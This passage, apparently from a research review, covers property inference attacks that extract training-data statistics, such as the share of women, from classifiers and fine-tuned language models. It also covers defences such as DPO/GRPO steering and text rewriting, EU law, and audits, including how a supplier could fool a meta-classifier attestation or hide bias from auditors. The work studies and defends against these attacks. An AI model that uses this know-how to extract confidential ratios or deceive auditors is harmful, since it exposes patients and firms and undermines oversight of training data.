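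Most of the improvement seems to come from adding the missing group, which makes fair fine-tuning similar to resampling in that respect. When Naidu removed the fairness penalty and kept everything else, the gap between men and women still fell to 4.2 points. The result also depends on the training data containing only one group. When men made up 50% to 90% of the records, the gap was at most 1.6 points before any defence, so the loss test had little to detect.

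Naidu tested only attacks that compare accuracy on two groups. The KL attack can distinguish many mixed datasets, so a small accuracy gap doesn't show that it would fail. Naidu's proof doesn't show this either, for the reason given earlier.

### Formal guarantees

Wanrong Zhang, Olga Ohrimenko and Rachel Cummings developed attribute privacy, which protects a fact about the whole dataset, such as a ratio, whereas differential privacy protects a single record. Distribution privacy protects the distribution that the records came from. Attribute privacy and distribution privacy both require any published result to be almost equally likely whatever the protected fact or distribution is.

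Such a guarantee would directly limit the attacker's accuracy in the distinguishing game. If every result were at most e^0.1 times as likely under either proportion of women, 50% or 20%, as under the other, no attack could be right more than 52.5% of the time. Training a useful model that satisfies the guarantee is difficult. Suri and colleagues describe a mechanism by Michelle Chen and Ohrimenko that provides distribution privacy for statistical queries, such as a published average, but does not cover trained models. When they wrote, no defence for trained models had a theoretical guarantee. Naidu adds that attribute privacy concerns how data are generated and does not directly provide a way to derive a limit on attacks from a trained model's measured behaviour.

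#### Shared text

QuanText applies this kind of guarantee to a different type of release, a collection of texts that the owner wants to share. For example, the owner of some political tweets might want to hide what proportion of them support legal abortion.

1. From public tweets, the owner builds a list of plausible mixes of topic, stance and sentiment.
2. The owner finds the few mixes on the list closest to the real one and picks one of them at random.
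3. A language model rewrites the tweets to fit the chosen mix, reusing phrases from the originals where it can. For example, it may turn a positive tweet about climate change into a negative one.

Changing sentiment and topic along with stance matters because an attacker could otherwise infer the hidden share from them.

The guarantee limits how much the release can improve an attacker's chance of guessing the exact share. If there is only one attribute, the list has γ mixes and the owner picks from the nearest k, the chance grows by a factor of at most γ/k. This assumes that the language model rewrites perfectly and that writing style reveals nothing. For medical conversations with γ/k = 2, the chance at most doubles.

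With several attributes, the owner makes a separate choice for each part of the mix, and the factors multiply. Wang and colleagues' formula gives 11 such choices for the tweets, so even with γ/k = 2, the limit is 2¹¹, or 2,048. The experiments measured shares to the nearest 0.01%, so an attacker with no prior knowledge has about one chance in 10,000 of guessing correctly. Under the guarantee, this chance can rise to about 20%. With γ/k = 3, the limit on this chance exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee.

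The experimental results are better than this suggests. As γ/k fell from 12 to 2, the error of an attacker who counted labelled tweets rose from about 1 to about 10 percentage points, while a combined score for the text's usefulness fell from 0.85 to 0.77. The protection also covers any model trained only on the released texts. But the texts are no longer true records of what people wrote, which would rule the method out for many medical uses.

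### Steering a language model after training

A company that has already fine-tuned a language model may not want to start again with resampled data. Huang and colleagues (2026) instead use two common alignment methods to adjust the finished model until it writes about women at a rate the company has chosen, such as 50%.

The first is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. The company has the model write patient messages in response to the prompts an attacker would use, and labels each message by sex. If fewer than half describe women, it prefers the messages about women and rejects those about men, and otherwise it does the reverse. For each pair, DPO minimises

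−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred message, y⁻ is the rejected one, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model assigns to a message now and before alignment. The function σ turns its input into a number between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred message becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

In each round of the other method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes 500 messages and the company calculates the share that are about women. If the share is too low, messages about women get a reward of 1 and messages about men get 0. If it is too high, the rewards are reversed. Training stops when the share is within three percentage points of the target.

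Huang and colleagues tested both defences on Llama-1 after fine-tuning it on whole ChatDoctor conversations with 30%, 50% or 70% women. They compared these defences with discarding conversations to balance the data before fine-tuning, and with changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The errors are in percentage points. The quality score measures how closely the model's medical answers resemble real doctors' replies.

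| Defence | Error, generation attack | Error, word-frequency attack | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Discarding conversations | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| Changing the temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 | 0.802 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |
| Attacker always answers 50% | 13 | 13 | – |

Both alignment methods made the generation attack no better than always guessing the same value, with no loss of quality. The word-frequency attack still beat that baseline by a wide margin. Alignment changes how often the model writes about women but doesn't directly control which words it uses, so the frequencies of some words still reflect the training data. For example, the frequency of "her" after alignment had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the original share of women.

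Discarding conversations protected against both attacks without reducing quality, so it was the better defence on this dataset for anyone able to retrain. Alignment, however, requires neither the original data nor a new round of fine-tuning. Alignment with DPO took less than half an hour on two GPUs, and with GRPO it took two to five hours, typically on four.

#### When the defence overshoots

DPO may reveal which sex was in the majority in the training data, even though its error of 17.4 points makes it look like the strongest protection in the table. After DPO, the share of women in the outputs was on average 4.3 points away from 50%. The error could be as high as 17.4 points only if almost none of these deviations were towards the true share. Models trained on 30% women must therefore usually have written about women more than half the time, and models trained on 70% women less than half.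 An attacker who knew that the company had used DPO could infer that the sex appearing less often in the outputs was the majority in the training data.

DPO makes overshooting likely, because the company decides at the start which sex to prefer and the model can continue past the target. GRPO recalculates the share in every round, so it can correct an overshoot. The word counts are also consistent with overshooting. Models trained on data with more women used "his" less often before alignment (correlation −0.93) but more often after DPO (+0.54).

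#### New prompts and the evidence on quality

The company also has to guess what the attacker will ask. With the four new prompts mentioned earlier, which were not used in alignment, the generation attack's average error was 4.2 points without a defence, 7.6 with GRPO and 11.7 with DPO. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the protection generalises, which is partly true, but the attack was again more accurate than a constant answer. GRPO was weakest against a prompt to imagine someone explaining their health concerns, where the error was only 4.6 points. An attacker could easily try many such prompts.

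The quality scores in the table are weak evidence that alignment is harmless. Llama-1 scored 0.846 before any fine-tuning on ChatDoctor, slightly higher than after it, so a model could keep its score even if alignment erased what it had learned from the conversations. The medical-calculation test on Qwen-2.5 is more informative, because fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 17% to 37%. Accuracy stayed at about 37% after DPO or GRPO, but fell to 35% when the company discarded data and to 31% when it changed the temperature.

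But that test had little leakage to prevent. After training on whole examples, the generation attack on the undefended model barely beat a constant answer. DPO raised the attack's error from 1.0 percentage points to 1.6, and GRPO raised it to 1.2, which was still slightly better than the constant answer. No single experiment therefore shows alignment stopping a serious leak while preserving something the model had clearly learned from the private data.

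Hiding two properties at once was harder. The target share was 5% for both mental disorders, which were already close to it, and digestive disorders, which made up 12.7% of the conversations. After alignment, about 8% of the outputs still concerned digestive disorders, so the defence had moved their share only a little more than halfway to the target.

As with most of these defences, Huang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who applies the same defence to the shadow models. The word-frequency attack needs 35 shadow models, and aligning each of them with DPO would add at most 18 hours on two graphics processors, much less than the fine-tuning takes.

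### The defences compared

The costs in this table come from different datasets, so small differences between them mean little.

| Defence | What the trainer must know | When it applies | Measured or likely cost | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Nothing about the property | During training | 0.9–2.3 points of task accuracy on census data | KL attack, including copied defence; loss test |
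| Label noise | Nothing about the property | Before training | 0.6–3.0 points on census data | KL attack |
| Adversarial training on altered images | Nothing about the property | During training | 1.2–15.9 points on photographs | KL attack |
| Resampling | The property and its value in every record | Before training | Discarded or repeated data; uneven errors between groups | KL attack, including copied defence; membership inference; for text, generation and word frequency |
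| Property unlearning | The property and the candidate values | After training | 0.2–0.8 points; thousands of shadow models | Meta-classifiers that read weights |
| Training against a meta-classifier | The property | During training | Under 0.2 points; 1,800 shadow models | Meta-classifiers that use queries |
| Fair fine-tuning | The property, with labelled data from the other group | After training | 0.6–8.6 points on the original group | Accuracy comparison only |
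| Alignment | The property and the attacker's likely prompts | After fine-tuning | Little measured loss; up to five hours of computing per model | Generation and word frequency |
| QuanText | The property and the attributes related to it | Before sharing text | Rewritten records; lower usefulness | Counting labelled texts |

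## What the leakage means for people, firms and auditors

A hospital's model might reveal that 70% of the patients in its training data were women. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Josep Domingo-Ferrer accepts that such a leak may embarrass the model's producer, but argues that it hardly harms the patients. By itself, the leaked ratio causes neither of the two kinds of disclosure that statisticians usually consider when data are published. These are identity disclosure, in which an attacker links an unnamed record to a person, and attribute disclosure, in which the attacker works out a person's confidential value, such as a diagnosis, with great precision.

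Researchers who study these attacks reply that the harm takes other forms. Rivals may learn business secrets, a hospital or a group may be stigmatized, and an attacker may find it easier to target individuals.

### What a ratio reveals about a person

The arithmetic mostly supports Domingo-Ferrer. Suppose an attacker knows that a neighbour's record was in the training data, and learns that 5% of the patients had HIV, not 1% as the attacker had assumed. The neighbour still probably doesn't have HIV. The attacker could be nearly certain either way only if the share of patients with HIV were close to 0% or 100%.

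Both sides agree that a ratio can also expose someone when the dataset covers very few people. Domingo-Ferrer's example is federated learning, in which each phone trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. If a phone holds its owner's health measurements, a property of that dataset is a fact about the owner. A device might instead hold data on a household of four, and the attacker might already know whether each of the other three has diabetes. An estimate of the share of the household with diabetes that is off by less than 12.5 percentage points would then reveal whether the fourth member has it.

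This attacker needs to see something that depends on the one device. Chase and colleagues describe earlier work in which a participant in federated learning inferred properties from the updates revealed in each round. A finished model that combines updates from thousands of phones mostly reflects their owners as a group.

Origin inference is harder to dismiss because the source can be a person, and detecting that person's contribution can reveal a diagnosis, as in the earlier example of the cancer database. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership inference can do this, but objects that the person can plausibly deny being in the dataset unless it covers a whole population, since the attacker may have detected someone with similar characteristics. That is a fair point about certainty, but an employer might act on a strong suspicion.

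There is less evidence that a leaked ratio helps with attacks on individuals. Zhou and colleagues used one to improve a membership attack, but the ratio supplied only a better starting guess.

Leaked statistics about a training dataset can stigmatize a whole group of people. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* gives the example of the fraction of a hospital's patients who have HIV. If a clinic became known for a high rate, people might suspect that anyone they saw there had HIV. Protecting individual records can't prevent this harm, which would affect patients equally whether or not their records were in the training data.

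Naidu suggests that an insurer could find out whether a hospital had trained a sepsis model mainly on intensive-care or emergency patients, and use the answer to discriminate when setting premiums. I find this less convincing, because the insurer would have to connect the training data to the people it insures, and it could probably learn more about them from its own claims records.

### Business secrets

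Firms have a clearer reason to object to this leakage. Chase and colleagues imagine a financial company that is willing to share a fraud detector but not the volume of each type of transaction it handles, and small companies that share a model for targeting discounts but want to keep their sales of each product private. A company that fine-tunes a language model on customer-service conversations could similarly reveal what its typical customer is like.

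These examples are hypothetical, and they would be harder to carry out than they sound because the attacks estimate only shares. A rival who learned that 3% of the training records were international transfers would still need the total number of transactions, perhaps from an annual report, to estimate the number of transfers.

The proportions in the training data may also differ from those in the business. Fraud is rare, so a developer might keep every fraudulent transaction and only a sample of the others. If 0.2% of a bank's transactions are fraudulent and the developer keeps 2% of the legitimate ones, fraud makes up about 9% of the training data. A perfect attack would return 9%, and a rival who took that for the bank's fraud rate would overestimate it by a factor of 45.

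How much a rival could learn also depends on the model. Estimates as precise as those from language models fine-tuned on whole medical conversations would let it describe a firm's customers, but estimates like those from the census classifiers would rarely add much to what it could guess. A firm therefore has more reason to worry if it sells access to a generative model fine-tuned on unaltered customer records than if it offers a classifier.

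### What an attack on a deployed service requires

An attacker outside the laboratory needs four things, and queries are the easiest to get.

| Requirement | What the experiments usually provided | What an outsider could get |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Hundreds to a few thousand | Easy to buy if the service is open to customers |
| Representative data | Records from the same collection as the target's | The attacker's own records or public data, which may differ in other ways |
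| Candidate hypotheses | Two shares, one of them correct | A guess, or a wide range of possible shares |
| Knowledge of training | Type of model, training method, often the number of records | Partly available from public documents |

For the last requirement, *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) points to patents, white papers and company documentation. These sources might reveal a model's general design, but a company has little reason to publish every training setting.

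Attacking a generative model can take less preparation. The generation attack in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* needs only suitable prompts and a way to label the outputs. But few rivals would have everything the word-frequency attack needs: the original pretrained model, the fine-tuning method, the instruction template, the number of training records, and auxiliary data that differ from the target's only in the share the attacker wants to know.

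Most of the published evidence comes from models that researchers trained themselves. Some studies examined real products, such as commercial tokenisers, publicly released language models and Siri, where they had little success. None of this research involved a competitor extracting a confidential ratio from a hosted service and profiting from it.

That doesn't prove that nobody has done so, since a rival who succeeded would have no reason to announce it. Juarez and colleagues argue that a company can't reliably detect their black-box test, because the test doesn't need an unusual number of queries and its queries resemble ordinary ones.

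### How EU law treats facts about a dataset

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to ensure the GDPR is applied consistently across Europe, adopted draft guidance on this definition in July 2026. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

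Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), information is personal data only if it relates to a person and someone could distinguish that person from others by means they are reasonably likely to use. The statement "Seventy percent of the patients were women" describes a group without singling anyone out, so by this test it would normally not be personal data.

The draft warns, however, that aggregate data may relate to a person if some technique can extract facts about individuals from them, as in the household of four. Information about an organisation can also relate to someone connected with it if another party uses the information to evaluate or influence that person. An employer who learned a clinic's HIV rate and held it against an employee who attended the clinic might therefore be processing personal data, even though the rate alone identifies nobody.

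A separate question is whether the model itself contains personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the view that a trained model is always anonymous, and leaves regulators to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must be very unlikely, given the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set from the model;
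- someone obtains such data, intentionally or not, by querying the model.

Both conditions concern individuals, so a model could satisfy them and still reveal the exact share of women in its training data. Origin inference about a named person is more likely to count against a model, because the opinion mentions that membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios. Even when a developer has trained a model on unlawfully processed personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation if the developer shows that the finished model is anonymous and running it involves no other personal data.

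A hospital can't make its model anonymous just by forbidding customers to run these attacks. The EDPB's draft treats a contractual ban as a supplement to technical protection, not as equivalent to a legal prohibition, because the parties may change or ignore it.

The definition of personal data is in dispute. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* reports that the EDPB opposed a proposal in the Digital Omnibus, a package of EU reforms, to amend the definition. The amendment would have codified parts of a recent court ruling under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another.

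#### Trade secrets and public summaries

A firm that wants to keep a ratio in its training data secret would probably have to rely on trade-secret law. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects secret information if it has commercial value because it is secret and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it that way. A company's customer mix could qualify. But the directive also allows people to learn secrets by observing or testing a product that is available to the public, or one they lawfully possess if no valid duty restricts them. A firm that sold open access to a leaky model might therefore struggle to show that a rival's queries were unlawful. Terms of service could matter more here than under the GDPR, but it is uncertain whether they would be enough.

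The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. According to the Act's recitals, the summary should be broad and take account of trade secrets, and it might list the main data collections and explain the other sources. This could show whether a developer used a large, well-known collection, so that nobody has to infer it from the model. The summary need not list every small contributor or give the share of women in the data, and the requirement doesn't apply to a hospital's single-purpose disease classifier.

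### Auditing for missing groups

Domingo-Ferrer considers property inference more relevant to auditing training data for bias than to privacy. Juarez and colleagues designed such an audit for journalists and researchers who can query a company's model but don't have the company's cooperation. They look for a group distribution shift, in which a group's share of the training data differs from what it should be, but the distribution of records within each group is unchanged.

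Like an attacker, the auditor needs representative data and knowledge of the training method. If the standard is equal shares of men and women in the training data, the audit works as follows.

1. The auditor trains two models on balanced data. One is a shadow model and the other stands in for the company's model.
2. The auditor trains a simple classifier to tell these two models apart by their average accuracy on batches of queries.
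3. The auditor measures how much better this classifier does on queries about men than on queries about women.
4. The auditor repeats this with new random samples to see how large the difference becomes by chance.
5. The auditor puts the company's model in place of the stand-in and flags it if the difference is larger than in 90% of the balanced trials.

The last step fixes the false-positive rate at 10%. Juarez and colleagues tested the audit on models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and models that predict income. In the table, the larger group is white patients or men, and the smaller group is Asian patients or women.

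| Larger and smaller group in training | Warfarin: AUC | Warfarin: detected | Income: AUC | Income: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | 98% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.92 | 82% | 0.90 | 80% |
| 80% and 20% | 0.63 | 38% | 0.71 | 41% |
| 70% and 30% | 0.58 | 24% | 0.59 | 24% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.49 | 12% | 0.50 | 15% |

The abstract's figure of 80–100% AUC applies to cases in which the group was entirely absent. When women made up a fifth of the data, the audit failed to detect the imbalance more than half the time, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the data were balanced. A positive result would multiply the odds that the data were split 80–20 rather than evenly by about four.

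Comparing a model's accuracy on men and women is simpler than inferring the makeup of its training data, but it can mislead auditors. When 80% of the training records described men, the income model was still more accurate on women (80.3% compared with 77.5%). Accuracy gaps can also have other causes, and a company may reply that the task is harder for one group. It would have more difficulty dismissing evidence that it collected too few records from that group.

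Juarez and colleagues report that their audit far outperformed this simpler check, but their comparison looks unreliable. For income, the simpler check had an AUC of zero at 60% men, meaning that it ranked every pair of balanced and unbalanced models in the wrong order. The AUC should approach 0.50 as the mix approaches 50% men. Either the two sets of models differed in something besides the mix, or the calculation contains an error.

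They also checked whether the audit would react to an unrelated change. They kept equal numbers of young and old faces but took the photographs from two collections instead of one. The audit flagged 8% of these models, about the rate expected by chance. This suggests that it responds specifically to the mix of groups, although they tried only one such change.

### Checking a supplier's claims

A hospital that buys a model may want proof that its supplier trained it on a representative population. The supplier may refuse to show the records but cooperate in other ways. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) call such a proof property attestation. They cite a draft of the AI Act that required the data used to develop high-risk systems to have statistical properties appropriate to the people concerned.

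In the first method, the supplier hands over the model's weights, and the buyer runs a meta-classifier on the first layer. The test allowed some tolerance, so a claim of 50% women counted as true if the real share was 40%, 50% or 60%. Even with this tolerance, when the test was set to accept only 5% of false claims, it accepted just 13% of true claims of 50% women in census data, and when it was set to reject only 5% of true claims, it accepted 77% of false ones. It made no mistakes on datasets with no women or only women, but a buyer would rarely need the test for those.

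A dishonest supplier can also fool the meta-classifier by making small changes to the model's first layer. This worked every time with citation-network models. Training the meta-classifier on altered models stopped the attack in that case, but altered models trained on census data still passed up to 35% of the time, depending on the claimed share. Duddu and colleagues call the improved test robust, which seems too generous given the census results.

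Their second method uses cryptography. The supplier splits every training record into two random-looking parts and sends one to each of two independent servers. Together, the servers calculate the share of women and train the model without either seeing a record. The buyer receives the result and checks that the model matches the one on sale. This method makes no mistakes about the share as long as the servers follow the protocol and don't collude. However, training one small model this way took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of communication, so the method would be hard to scale up to a large model.

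Duddu and colleagues therefore combine the methods, running the meta-classifier first and letting rejected suppliers request the cryptographic check. This saves a lot of computation when the meta-classifier is reliable. But for a claim that the census training data is 50% women, 87% of honest suppliers would still need the cryptographic check.

Neither method establishes that the records are genuine. A supplier could invent records of women, train on them, and still prove that half its records were labelled "female". The buyer also has the model's weights and can use them to test for properties that the supplier never agreed to reveal.

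### Supporting a complaint about unauthorised use

Origin inference and dataset inference could help someone who suspects that a developer used their data without permission. But that person usually has the least access. In Wahdany and colleagues' tests on tabular models, an outsider's audit was far weaker than the developer's, even on the leakiest model. Given the error rates discussed earlier, a positive result is better used as grounds for requesting the developer's records than as proof of what they contain.

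When the data are personal, a regulator can make that request. The EDPB says that developers must be able to show that they comply with the GDPR, and that regulators should review the documentation behind any claim that a model is anonymous. A company that deploys someone else's model also has a reason to check, because if the model still contains personal data, regulators should consider whether the company appropriately assessed how the developer obtained them. An audit result could prompt that assessment even if it would not settle a court case.

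### When a defence hides bias

A technique that stops a rival from learning that most of a hospital's patients were men can also stop an auditor from learning it. Naidu describes an audit to check whether a dataset is mostly male as a realistic instance of the same game his defence is meant to defeat.

Some defences, such as Naidu's fair fine-tuning, can hide an imbalance in the training data from an audit while also reducing the unequal treatment it causes. In income models first trained only on men, fair fine-tuning cut the largest difference between the sexes in true or false positive rates from 78 percentage points to 4.3.

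Other defences can hide an imbalance without repairing it. A supplier could pass an attestation test by training its model against a meta-classifier, as Stock and colleagues did. A company could use alignment to make a language model write about women more often, but this wouldn't teach the model anything about women's symptoms if the original conversations came mostly from men.

An auditor can catch some of this by measuring the model's mistakes on new, labelled records from each group, which can reveal wrong diagnoses even when the ratio looks balanced. To find out why the mistakes occur, the auditor may still need the training records or a cryptographic proof about them. A hospital could keep the ratio from the public and give an independent auditor access under a duty of confidentiality.
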